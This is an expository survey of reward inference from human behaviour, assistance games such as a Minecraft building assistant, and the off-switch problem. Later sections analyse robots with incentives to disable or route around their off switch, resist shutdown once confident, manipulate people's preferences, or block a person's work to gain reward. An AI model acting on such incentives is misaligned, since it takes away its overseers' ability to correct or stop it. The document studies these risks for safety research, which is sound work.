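### Missing information and short recordings

Real data adds problems that the theorem doesn't cover. Steinhardt and Evans (2017), in a blog post on model misspecification, describe someone who walks to a café and finds it closed. If the learner assumes that people know everything relevant, it will infer that this person wanted a walk. If it wrongly assumes that an action was available to someone, it may infer that they strongly preferred not to take it.

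In a simulation of procrastination, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious but important task and does it on the last possible day. A rational person would do it at once or never, because waiting only adds to the burden. After she has relaxed for six days, a model that assumes noisy rationality assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she finally finishes it, the model treats all her behaviour as random error, and its estimate returns roughly to where it started. A model that allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

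Long-term plans are especially easy to misread. Suppose a person does boring work for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which they enjoy boring work predicts their behaviour correctly 99 per cent of the time. A model that includes the goal but has some details wrong may predict less accurately, so training for accurate prediction could favour the wrong explanation. Internet companies mostly hold short records of many people, or long records that cover only what someone does online. These might show a student reading course notes every day but leave out the exam and the job it led to.

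These failures come from the data as well as the assumptions. In a note introducing the post, Shah points out that short recordings would not be a problem for a learner that had the person's whole policy, including what the student would do if someone cancelled the exam. Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem applies even to that learner.

### How accurate the model of a person has to be

Bias can make a person's reward easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated eight kinds of departure from perfect rationality, including random error, optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control. The simulations used small random tasks with 64 possible rewards, and the learner knew exactly how each simulated person chose. For seven of the eight kinds, some degree of irrationality made the reward easier to infer than perfect rationality did.

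A simulated driver shows how this can happen. The driver has one of four rewards, which weight speed differently. If the driver plans seven steps ahead, the sensible manoeuvre is to merge between two other cars whatever the weight, so merging reveals almost nothing about the reward. If the driver plans only three steps ahead, one who cares a lot about speed leaves the road to overtake, while the others merge. The learner typically gave the true reward a probability of about 50 per cent when the driver planned three steps ahead, and about 25 per cent, no better than chance, when the driver planned seven.

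This benefit depends on knowing the bias. When Chan and colleagues' learner wrongly assumed noisy rationality, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour. In many cases, a learner that modelled the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed noisy rationality.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small error in the model of a person can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Given any set of recordings with continuous actions, such as steering angles, one can construct a person who differs arbitrarily little from the assumed model, yet whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The construction is unrealistic because it changes the probabilities only at the exact actions in the recordings, and a real bias is unlikely to affect a steering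 angle of 12.37 degrees without also affecting 12.38.

They also proved a reassuring result for people whose choices respond more regularly to the reward:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average gap between the real and assumed choices

The gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and c measures how sharply the choices depend on the reward. Halving the gap halves the limit on the error. Roughly, the condition is that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. Many plausible biases seem to meet this condition, but Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task where it fails.

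The researchers tested the idea with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a clone on recordings of their play to stand in for the real human policy, then gave the learner a series of models ranging from nearly perfect play to the clone. The error in the inferred reward fell as the models got closer to the clone, with no sign that a small mistake in the model could ruin the result. But the learner had to infer only one number, the position of the landing pad.

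Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which mistakes each standard model tolerates, given unlimited data and no restriction on the reward. They used two standards of success, one requiring the inferred reward to have the same best policies as the true one, and the other requiring it to rank all policies in the same order.

| Assumed model of the person | Errors tolerated, same best policies | Errors tolerated, same ranking of all policies |
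|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | None | Cannot recover the ranking even with no error |
| Noisy rationality | Any, if the person tries every action but takes the best ones most often | Wrong noise level only |
| Maximum entropy | No simple rule | Wrong weight on entropy only |

The assumption of noisy rationality is therefore safe for finding the best policy if people usually choose correctly, however irregular their mistakes are. It fails when a bias makes the worse choice the usual one, as with someone who gives in to the doughnut shop on most days.

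None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics. For example, suppose somebody values a meal three times as much as a snack, but takes a snack now instead of a meal two steps away. If their discount factor is 0.5, the delayed meal is worth 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 snacks, so the choice is rational. A learner that assumes a factor of 0.9 will infer that a meal is worth at most 1/0.81, or about 1.2 snacks. It will then choose the snack on their behalf, although with the true values and a factor of 0.9 it would have chosen the meal, worth 3 × 0.81 = 2.43 snacks. Skalse and Abate found this result surprising because researchers often choose the discount factor rather arbitrarily.

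Skalse and Abate's first analysis classed two rewards as either equivalent or different, without measuring how far apart they were. Their 2024 paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measures that distance and concludes that very mild errors in the model can still lead to very large errors in the reward. Skalse and Abate object to the squared error that Hong and colleagues used, because it can be tiny even when two rewards imply opposite behaviour. For example, if one reward function gives an action 0.001, another gives it −0.001, and both give zero to everything else, the squared error is tiny, but the first rewards the action and the second penalises it. Skalse and Abate's distance is zero only when two rewards rank all policies identically, and it never exceeds 1.

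They also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward, which most real problems don't have. This helps explain why the two groups reached such different conclusions. If an engineer knows everything about the goal except the position of a landing pad, a wrong model of the person can do little damage. Without such knowledge, the same mistake can change the meaning of the whole reward. The encouraging results therefore apply best to narrow tasks and give little support for inferring a person's values in general from a slightly wrong model.

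### Where the missing assumptions could come from

One source is people's shared judgement of what counts as a mistake. Nearly everyone would agree that a person who drops their keys down a drain didn't want to lose them. People agree less on harder questions. Mindermann and Armstrong cite experiments on the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, in which people disagreed about which choices were rational and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Shared judgement may therefore be enough for a household robot that has to recognise slips, but not for a system that advises people on risks or careers.

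Another source is what people say they want. Evans and colleagues mention a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. The smoker's behaviour hides this wish, but asking would reveal it. Strictly, the theorem covers speech as well, because speaking is also behaviour, and an anti-rational speaker would always report the opposite of the truth. The modest assumption that people usually mean what they say rules this out. Their answers still aren't fully reliable, since the order of the questions can change what people say about their values, and people often fail to notice their own biases.

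Language models could supply many such assumptions without anyone having to write them down. Human writing often mentions regret, temptation and error, and a model trained on it can readily suggest that someone who walked to a closed café wanted something to drink. But that writing is still human behaviour, and an engineer who trusts the model's interpretation is making a normative assumption. The model's judgement is also likely to be least reliable where people disagree, as they often do about research proposals.

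Evidence from inside a person's head could also help. The appendices to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win his money, and call because her cards are good. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and call because his confidence suggests his cards are better. The two rewards are exact opposites but lead to the same action. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether she used her cards or Bob's behaviour to estimate her chances. With a human brain, we would first have to work out which activity represents the cards.

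A robot can also ask for better evidence. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) builds on the observation that people pay uneven attention to different aspects of a task. Somebody showing a robot how to carry a cup might concentrate on keeping it upright and forget how close it passes to a laptop. The robot directs the person's attention to the aspects that the first demonstrations left unclear, then collects new demonstrations. The learner assumes that the same reward lies behind both sets but gives each set its own noise level for each aspect, so a careless first demonstration no longer counts as evidence that the person doesn't care about the laptop. This works only if people demonstrate an aspect more reliably once the robot has drawn their attention to it. That is a normative assumption, but experimenters can test it on tasks with a known goal.

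Such assumptions matter even more when the machine can change the behaviour it learns from. Suppose a manipulative advertisement leads people to buy a product. A naive learner concludes that they like it, but the purchases also fit the explanation that their preferences stayed the same and the advertisement interfered with their planner. The appendices classify an action by the machine as overriding someone's preferences if it puts them in a situation where they act badly according to their own reward. They also show that a machine can have an incentive to do this. If it assigns even a small probability to manipulated people really wanting what they now choose, it may score highly by giving them wants that are very easy to satisfy.

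## A building assistant in Minecraft that learns the goal while helping

Most of the learners described so far watch a person first and act later, when it may be too late to correct a wrong guess about the reward. In an assistance game, a person and a machine act in the same world and share the same reward, but only the person knows what it is, so the machine learns it while helping. In 2025, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, used such a game to train an assistant that helps people build houses in Minecraft without itself seeing the plans.

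### Two players and one reward

Alan Fern and colleagues (2014) studied a machine that helps a person reach a hidden goal, and treated the person as part of the machine's environment. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the person a second player, who can choose actions partly for what they teach the machine. Their game has these parts:

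(S, {A_H, A_R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ)

S, T and γ are the states, dynamics and discount factor, as in an ordinary MDP. A_H and A_R are the actions available to the human and the robot. Θ is the set of possible goals, and R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) is the reward for taking actions a_H and a_R in state s when the goal is θ. P₀ gives the probability of each starting state and goal, and both players know it. Only the human knows the actual θ, which stays the same throughout the game, so the robot has to infer it from what the human does.

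Because the person and the robot share a reward, both gain when the person teaches and the robot learns, with no added bonus for either. Under a literal reading of IRL, a robot that watched people in the morning would adopt their reward and try to get coffee for itself. The shared reward in this game avoids that problem because the robot scores when the person gets coffee.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the players can play optimally using only the current state and the robot's belief, meaning the probability it gives to each goal. This makes the game exponentially easier to solve than general two-player games with private information, but still hard. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gave another exponential speedup and dropped the assumption that the person acts rationally. Even so, researchers had tested only very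 small versions of these games, mostly with ten or fewer possible goals.

### Why the best performer may not be the best teacher

IRL usually assumes that a demonstrator performs the task as well as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a small example to prove that performing it that way can be the wrong way to teach. A person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and at first the robot treats every θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The person goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

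Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples. A robot that expects expert behaviour infers only that θ is below 0.5. The average of the remaining values is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot infers that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each. The totals are

two staples: 2 × 0.51 + 90 × 0.51 = 46.92

one of each: 1 + 50 = 51

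The person gives up 0.02 on their own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. Making one of each is better when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55, because 51 is then more than both 92θ and 92(1 − θ). An expert who ignored the robot would have a reason to make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5. A robot that knows the person is teaching in this way still gives the same replies, so neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

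The researchers also tested teaching on a grid with several areas of high reward. A simulated person guided the robot for the first half of the time, and the robot then started from a random square and acted alone. The teacher chose the demonstration τ that maximised

φ(τ) · θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

φ(τ) is the list of feature totals along the demonstration, φ_θ is the list the robot would expect from someone with reward θ, and η sets how much reward the teacher gives up to make the two similar. In the example shown, an expert went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. The teacher visited both good areas. Over 500 random rewards, robots that learned from the teacher lost less reward than those that learned from the expert.

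Teaching worked best when the robot assumed a moderately noisy demonstrator. A robot that assumes perfect demonstrations can't tell apart rewards that share the same best path, and one that assumes random movement learns nothing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to teach rather than perform the task optimally.

### Helping to build an unseen house

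*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applied the assistance game to a much larger problem. A person and an assistant build in a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 positions, each holding one of ten block types, including air. At each step, a player can move, place a block, break a block or wait. The person sees the goal house as a transparent blueprint. The assistant sees only the blocks and the person's actions, and the two can't talk. Each correct placement or removal earns both players 1 point, and each incorrect one loses them 1 point.

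The houses came from an earlier study in which people built whatever they liked, and the researchers set some aside for testing. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, far too many to list a probability for each, so a neural network predicts the probability of each block type at each grid position in the finished house. For example, if the network predicts a 70 per cent chance of brick in an empty position and a 30 per cent chance that it should stay empty, placing a brick there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average. If the chance of brick is only 40 per cent, placing it is worth −0.2, and the assistant does better to wait for more evidence.

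The network also predicts the person's next action, estimates the value of the current situation and suggests moves for the assistant. The assistant chooses between moves with Monte Carlo tree search, the method that DeepMind's AlphaZero used for chess and Go. The search tries one of the assistant's moves in simulation, samples a likely human reply from the network's predictions, and estimates the reward from the predicted house. When it reaches a situation it has not yet considered, it stops and uses the network's value estimate. After many simulations, the assistant favours the move that the search tried most often. Training then adjusts the network to better match the search's choices, the person's real actions and the true house.

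Separating prediction from action was important. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard form of reinforcement learning, has to learn both from the reward alone. Early in training, most of the blocks the PPO assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues improved PPO by rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks. They warn that this could be dangerous, because an assistant might then stop the person from building so that it can place the blocks itself. With a simulated partner, the best PPO assistant built 7 per cent of the house and AssistanceZero built 27 per cent. The partner needed 200 building actions alone, 191 with the PPO assistant and 158 with AssistanceZero.

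### A simulated person to practise with

The assistant needed millions of practice steps, far more than volunteers could provide, so the researchers had to simulate the person. They recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions, half of them alone and half with an experienced player who helped without seeing the plan. They then compared several kinds of simulated builder with real people:

| Builder | House complete after 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes | Error in predicting real people's actions |
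|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner that maximises reward | 97% | 100% | 100% | 6.85 |
| Approximately noisily rational | 96% | 99% | 100% | 12.23 |
| Clone of the recordings | 17% | 41% | 71% | 1.89 |
| Clone combined with planning | 44% | 75% | 91% | 1.98 |
| Real people | 42% | 80% | 95% | – |

The last column is for people building alone, and lower is better. The two builders based on reward worked much too fast and predicted people badly. The clone predicted individual actions best, but its small errors added up, as they did for cloned drivers, and it fell behind people's pace. The fourth builder uses tree search to find moves that make progress, guided by the clone's estimate of what a person would do. It came closest to people's speed and predicted their actions almost as accurately as the clone.

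The researchers trained a separate assistant with each simulated builder and tested it with all the others. The assistants trained with the two reward-based builders did worst, so noisy rationality, the usual assumption in IRL, was a poor basis for training here.

### Sixteen people and four ways of building

Laidlaw and colleagues also built two assistants by imitation. The first learned to predict a builder's next action from 10,000 simulated sessions with the plan hidden, much as a code-completion tool learns from finished programs. They made the second by training a copy of the first on the recordings of the human helper, which is like supervised fine-tuning for a chatbot. The table shows results from 1,000 test sessions with the best simulated builder.

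| Assistant | House complete | Builder's actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder's next action | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also copies a human helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The human helper appears in only about nine sessions, so more recordings might have made the copy more useful. But the comparison also shows that the assistance game needed little human data. AssistanceZero learned to help from the reward, with a partner built from the same 18 sessions, and didn't need anyone to demonstrate good assistance.

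Sixteen real people then tested the assistants. Each built the same house five times: first for practice, then, in random order, alone, with the copied helper, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. They weren't told which assistant was which. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone (one-sided test, 5 per cent level). On a five-point scale of helpfulness, AssistanceZero averaged 3.1, the copied helper 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. The 90 per cent margins of error are 0.3 to 0.5 points, much smaller than the difference between the two machines.

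Participants were particularly impressed by how the assistant responded to corrections. In one session it built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. Nobody had programmed it to do this. Breaking a block is evidence about the goal, and the network had learned that houses tend to have level walls.

These results depend on conditions that most real tasks lack. The participants knew exactly what they wanted because they had a fixed blueprint on the screen. The test houses came from the same collection as the training houses, so the assistant began with a good idea of what people build. Misplaced blocks are quick to remove, so it was reasonable to let the assistant act on a guess without asking. An assistant that merges a car into traffic or deletes files would need to be much more certain before acting without asking.

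### When the two players misread each other

An assistance game still needs a model of how the person behaves. If that model is wrong, the assistant can misinterpret even a cooperative person, for the same reasons that behaviour alone provably does not reveal preferences. Teaching can make this worse because it relies on a shared convention. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies games where the person uses actions purely as signals. The machine can then learn as well as possible, but the result can be arbitrarily bad if the machine decodes the signals differently from how the person encodes them.

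*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) argues that the person is nevertheless better off if the robot expects to be taught. In its example, a person and a robot each have one block left to place, and the person goes first. Shape A needs both blocks at the side. Shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. If the robot assumes that the person simply builds well, a block at the side raises its probability for shape A from b to 2b/(1 + b), because someone building B would start there only half the time. If b is 0.2, the probability rises only to 0.33, so the robot still considers B more likely and puts its block on top. If the person starts on top, the robot puts its block at the side. Either way they build shape B, so a person who wants A can't get it.

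A robot that expects to be taught will reason that someone who wanted B would start on top to avoid any doubt, so it takes a block at the side as a clear sign of A. The signal takes the person no extra effort, and they can now get either shape whatever the robot believed at first. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac say that this extra control is valuable even if the robot's model of the person is inaccurate.

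That control also has a drawback, which we can see from the same numbers. If the person wants A 20 per cent of the time, the first robot always builds B and is right in 80 per cent of cases. The second robot is always right with a person who knows the convention. If the person doesn't know it, the robot is wrong whenever they want B and happen to start at the side, so it is right in only 60 per cent of cases. The second robot is better for people who have had time to learn how it interprets their actions, but can be worse for a newcomer.

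### Asking first or acting first

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in the same way, with messages as the actions. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge from the full task description whether the assistant had completed it. They expect this to reduce the assistant's incentive to deceive, since fooling the user would not improve its score. But the score would be only as reliable as the model judging it, whereas in Minecraft the software has the blueprint and can count the correct blocks.

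*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies assistance games to language models without any training. The assistant lists several things the user might mean, assigns each a probability, and simulates both asking a question and acting at once. It asks only if asking has the higher expected value after subtracting a penalty for the burden on the user.

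Suppose a request has two possible meanings, one 60 per cent likely and the other 40 per cent, and that the right action is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. If the assistant can't undo its action, acting on the likelier meaning is worth 0.6 on average. If asking a question first reduces the value by 0.1, asking is worth 0.9, so the assistant should ask. But if the user can correct a mistake afterwards for the same reduction of 0.1, acting first is worth 1 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.96, so the assistant should act without asking. Even when the assistant is equally unsure of the goal, it may therefore be right to act alone if mistakes are easy to correct and to ask first if they aren't.

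In a simulated kitchen, this assistant satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent while asking roughly five times as many questions. In a separate test on ambiguous questions, ordinary reasoning models asked for clarification less often when they had more time to think. Language models played all the users in these tests, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues name trials with real people as an important next step. Real users are less orderly, and *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) mentions that they rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated.

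Corrections are also useful only if the person can judge what the assistant has done. A programmer may reject a large improvement to some code because checking it would take all afternoon. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, model this by subtracting a cost that grows with the size of the change:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ(gain − ρ · g(d))))

Here d is the size of the change, g(d) is the difficulty of checking it, ρ is how much that difficulty puts the person off, and κ is how decisively they respond. In one of the researchers' examples, the gain from a change is d and the difficulty of checking it subtracts d²/2, so the person is equally likely to accept or refuse a change of size 2. The assistant would learn most about ρ by proposing a change of size about 3, which the person would accept less than one time in five. To learn what someone can check, an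 assistant must therefore sometimes propose changes they will probably refuse. So far the researchers have tested this only in simulation.

### When the goal changes along the way

The game defined in 2016 has one θ, which the person knows from the start and which never changes. Someone building their own house might not know what kind of roof they want until they see the walls, and might then want something different because of what the assistant has already built. *The Specification Trap* (2025) draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin to make a more basic objection. If some human values can't be measured on a common scale, the single true reward the assistant is trying to estimate doesn't exist.

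Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, examine what happens when the machine itself can change the person's reward. Russell and Dragan, who helped to create the 2016 game, are among the authors. They extend the MDP so that each action affects both the next state and the next reward function:

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He values the first one at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each later one at +100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, the best plan over three or more steps is to convert him. Scoring every step by his initial preferences avoids this, but if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his reward, the system will try to keep him one.

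Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each rule either encourages some influence that people might object to or makes the system too cautious to be useful. This happens even though they assume that the reward and its changes are fully known, so better inference from behaviour would not solve the problem. Somebody still has to decide which changes are legitimate, because a teacher and a manipulator both change what people want, and the mathematics can be identical for both.

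One reply is to extend the game. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) lets the person's hidden information change from round to round. Over time, the players achieve at least about 63 per cent of the reward of the best joint strategy, and no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share. But the changes are fixed before the game begins, so the result applies only if the assistant does not influence the person's wishes.

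Carroll and colleagues reply, more practically, that people help friends whose wishes change, and usually do so acceptably without a theory of which wishes should count, so machines may be able to do the same. They also propose a cautious rule, under which the system may act only if every version of the person that could result would consider the outcome at least as good as if the system had done nothing. Good teaching might pass this test, but in Bob's case only doing nothing passes. In such cases, they suggest asking whether anyone should build the system at all.

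## The off-switch game and the obedient robot

People who disliked what the Minecraft assistant was building could break a block, and the assistant would change its plan. A stronger correction is to switch the machine off. In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing imagined people using this safeguard by turning off the power "at strategic moments". But as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", so a machine with a fixed goal has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, even if nobody gave it an instinct for survival.

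*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this problem as an assistance game and proves that the robot has no reason to disable its off switch if the person always uses it correctly.

### Acting, stopping or proposing

The game has one robot, one person and one possible act. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once and bypass the person, for example by disabling the switch.
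- It can switch itself off.
- It can propose the act and wait. The person then either allows the act or switches the robot off.

The robot's action is worth U to the person, and switching the robot off is worth 0. The robot's payoff is the same as the person's, but only the person knows U.

Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.7 to the act being worth +10 and 0.3 to it being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. A person who never makes mistakes will allow the act if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so deferring to them has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

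The theorem says that deferring to a faultless person is never worse than the other two options. It is strictly better if the robot gives some probability to the act being good and some to its being bad. The advantage over the best alternative is

Δ = min(P(U > 0) × average gain, P(U < 0) × average loss)

In the example, deferring adds an expected gain of 7 over switching off and avoids an expected loss of 6 from acting at once. Acting at once is the better of those two alternatives, so the advantage of deferring is 6.

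In an ordinary Markov decision process, uncertainty about the reward makes no difference, because the agent can't learn more about the reward and so acts as though it were its average, here 1. The off switch changes this because the person's decision is evidence about U. If lightning hit the switch half the time, regardless of U, waiting would be worth only 0.5 and the robot would do better to act at once. So the robot has a reason to wait only if it is uncertain about the reward and the person's decision depends on that reward.

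### When the person makes mistakes

Suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the act is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.3 × e × 20 = 7 − 13e

This is more than 1 as long as e is below 6/13, or about 46 per cent, so a robot that knows so little benefits from consulting even a poor supervisor.

As the robot learns more about the person's reward, it becomes more confident that the act is good:

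| Probability that the act is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a faultless person | Error rate below which deferring wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

The person is as reliable in the last row as in the first. Only what the robot has learned changes, so successful reward inference gradually removes the robot's reason to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot certain of the person's reward will defer only to someone who never errs.

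*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) works out the value of each option for any beliefs, with separate error rates for good and bad acts. On this analysis, a confident robot has more reason to defer to a careless supervisor than to an overcautious one. In the third row of the table, deferring is worth 9.9 × 0.97 = 9.6 if the person stops every bad act but also 3 per cent of the good ones, so the robot does better to bypass them. Deferring is worth 9.9 − 0.1 = 9.8 if the person allows every good act and misses half of the bad ones, so the robot should still do it. Most engineers would probably prefer the overcautious supervisor for a dangerous machine.

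The size of the possible loss matters as much as its probability. If the bad outcome were worth −2,000 instead of −20, a 1 per cent chance of it would give acting at once an expected value of −10.1. Switching itself off would then be better for the robot than acting, and deferring would be better still if the person erred less than about 33 per cent of the time. A robot that still allows for rare disasters therefore has a good reason to defer, however much it has learned about ordinary cases.

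Real people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. For a noisily rational person and a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the robot's belief about U, π′ is how steeply the person's chance of allowing the act rises with U, and a correction is any decision that overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of the corrections being informative, which grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the person's decisions follow U. The second term is the loss the corrections would cause if they were random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool. The goal is clear and the toddler's decisions reveal little about the driving, so the car should not offer the child an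 off switch.

An engineer could try to keep a robot deferential by making it more uncertain than the evidence justifies, but this would make it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, replaced the assumed beliefs with ones that a robot learns from data. In their example, a person compares risottos with different amounts of butter, and the robot estimates how much the person likes each amount. In 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy comparisons, they tried four ways of estimating this. The one that kept only a single best estimate, as an ordinary neural network does, never deferred. The three that kept a range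 of estimates deferred in some cases. Benavoli and colleagues therefore recommend against learning people's preferences with models that have no measure of uncertainty. They also proved that if communication has any cost, a robot with no uncertainty won't defer even to a faultless person. Following their recommendation would only delay the problem, because the range of estimates narrows as the robot collects more comparisons.

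### What happens once the robot has learned all it can

A robot that stops deferring to humans does little harm if it has learned the right goal, but it is dangerous if it has confidently learned the wrong one.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves pointed out a related limitation, which is that the robot in their game can learn only from the person's decision about the switch. If it had other sources of information, it might do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs elsewhere and then decide. Suppose it could find out for certain whether the act is good by studying the person's old messages, and that doing so would reduce its reward by c. Disabling the switch and studying the messages would be worth 7 − c, compared with 7 − 13e for deferring. If the person errs 10 per cent of the time, the robot would disable the switch and study the messages whenever c is less than 1.3.

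Critics at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, developed this into an objection called the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it and prints an exchange between Yudkowsky and Russell. In its deliberately absurd example, a robot is sure that people want the universe filled with paperclips in their favourite colour, and is unsure only of the colour. When people try to switch it off, it has a reason to cooperate because they know the colour and it doesn't. But it could also resist, ask them the colour and then make the paperclips. Once it knows the colour, it has no reason left to defer. If it can foresee learning the colour, it has a reason to protect itself from the start.

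Russell replied that the example depends on an unreasonable prior, the probabilities the robot starts with. The robot has to give zero probability to every goal that doesn't involve paperclips, and no evidence can raise a probability of zero. A sensible designer would never rule out so much. Russell argued that even if the prior excluded the true goal, it might include one so close that pursuing it gave people 99.9 per cent of the best possible result, probably far more than they could achieve alone.

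Russell also argued that continuing to observe is an act. If people might object to it, for example because the robot is blocking a railway line, the off-switch theorem applies, and the robot should propose to keep observing and wait for a response. If observing is certain to be harmless, nobody needs to stop it.

Yudkowsky answered that a robot stops gathering evidence when it expects to learn nothing more useful, which can happen long before it is certain. It then maximises the average of the goals it still considers possible. Yudkowsky expects this average to be disastrously far from what people value under any learning rule they can write down today. A perfect rule would make the machine do what people want, but if the rule contained a mistake, people still couldn't stop the machine.

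Russell's argument about observing is sound if the person never makes mistakes. But if the person sometimes refuses harmless requests, the robot has the same reason to observe without permission as to act without it. The 99.9 per cent figure also assumes that an almost correct goal leads to an almost correct result. Skalse and Abate's results on slightly wrong models of a person give a reason to doubt this. But Yudkowsky's claim about every known learning rule is an unproved prediction. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the dispute depends on whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of human wishes that no evidence would correct. The off-switch game can't settle this, because it assumes that the robot's probabilities are right.

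*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) identifies two further assumptions. The robot must value learning, and it must be certain that it is learning the person's actual preferences.

### A mistake in the program

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) showed that an ordinary programming error can have the same effect as a bad prior. In Carey's example, a risky act is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the act is worth either 2 or −50. Only the person knows θ. A safe act is always worth 1. The robot learns about θ from the person's orders, but one robot in ten has a sign error in its program and calculates the value of the risky act as 2 + 52θ.

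A faulty robot calculates that the risky act is worth 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky act whatever the person orders and however accurately it has learned θ. In 5 per cent of cases the robot is faulty and θ is 1, which results in a loss of 50 and lowers the average result by 2.5. The remaining cases can add at most 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, so the average is negative whatever the person does. An off switch that the robot can ignore doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects to gain by continuing.

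Carey then supposed that engineers wire the switch so that the robot always obeys it. The person can now order the safe act first and a shutdown later. A working robot produces 1, a faulty one stops in time and produces 0, and the average is 0.9. But if the faulty robot can take a route on which the switch doesn't work, it will, and the average becomes negative again.

An engineer might try to prevent this by rewarding the robot for shutting down. If the reward is large, even a working robot shuts down and benefits nobody. If the reward exactly equals what the robot expects from continuing, small incentives decide what it does. It won't avoid the switch if doing so loses it even a little, but it will if it could use the switch's parts.

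Carey accepts that the original theorems hold when the robot's prior and reward function are correct. But people need an off switch mainly when something else has failed. A prior broad enough to cover every possible mistake would take far too much computation, and any shortcuts would also have to be free of errors. Carey instead proposes a small, simple shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, in a robot that has no reason to damage it and a slight reason to keep it. Carey thinks such a system could fit into an assistance game, but does not construct one.

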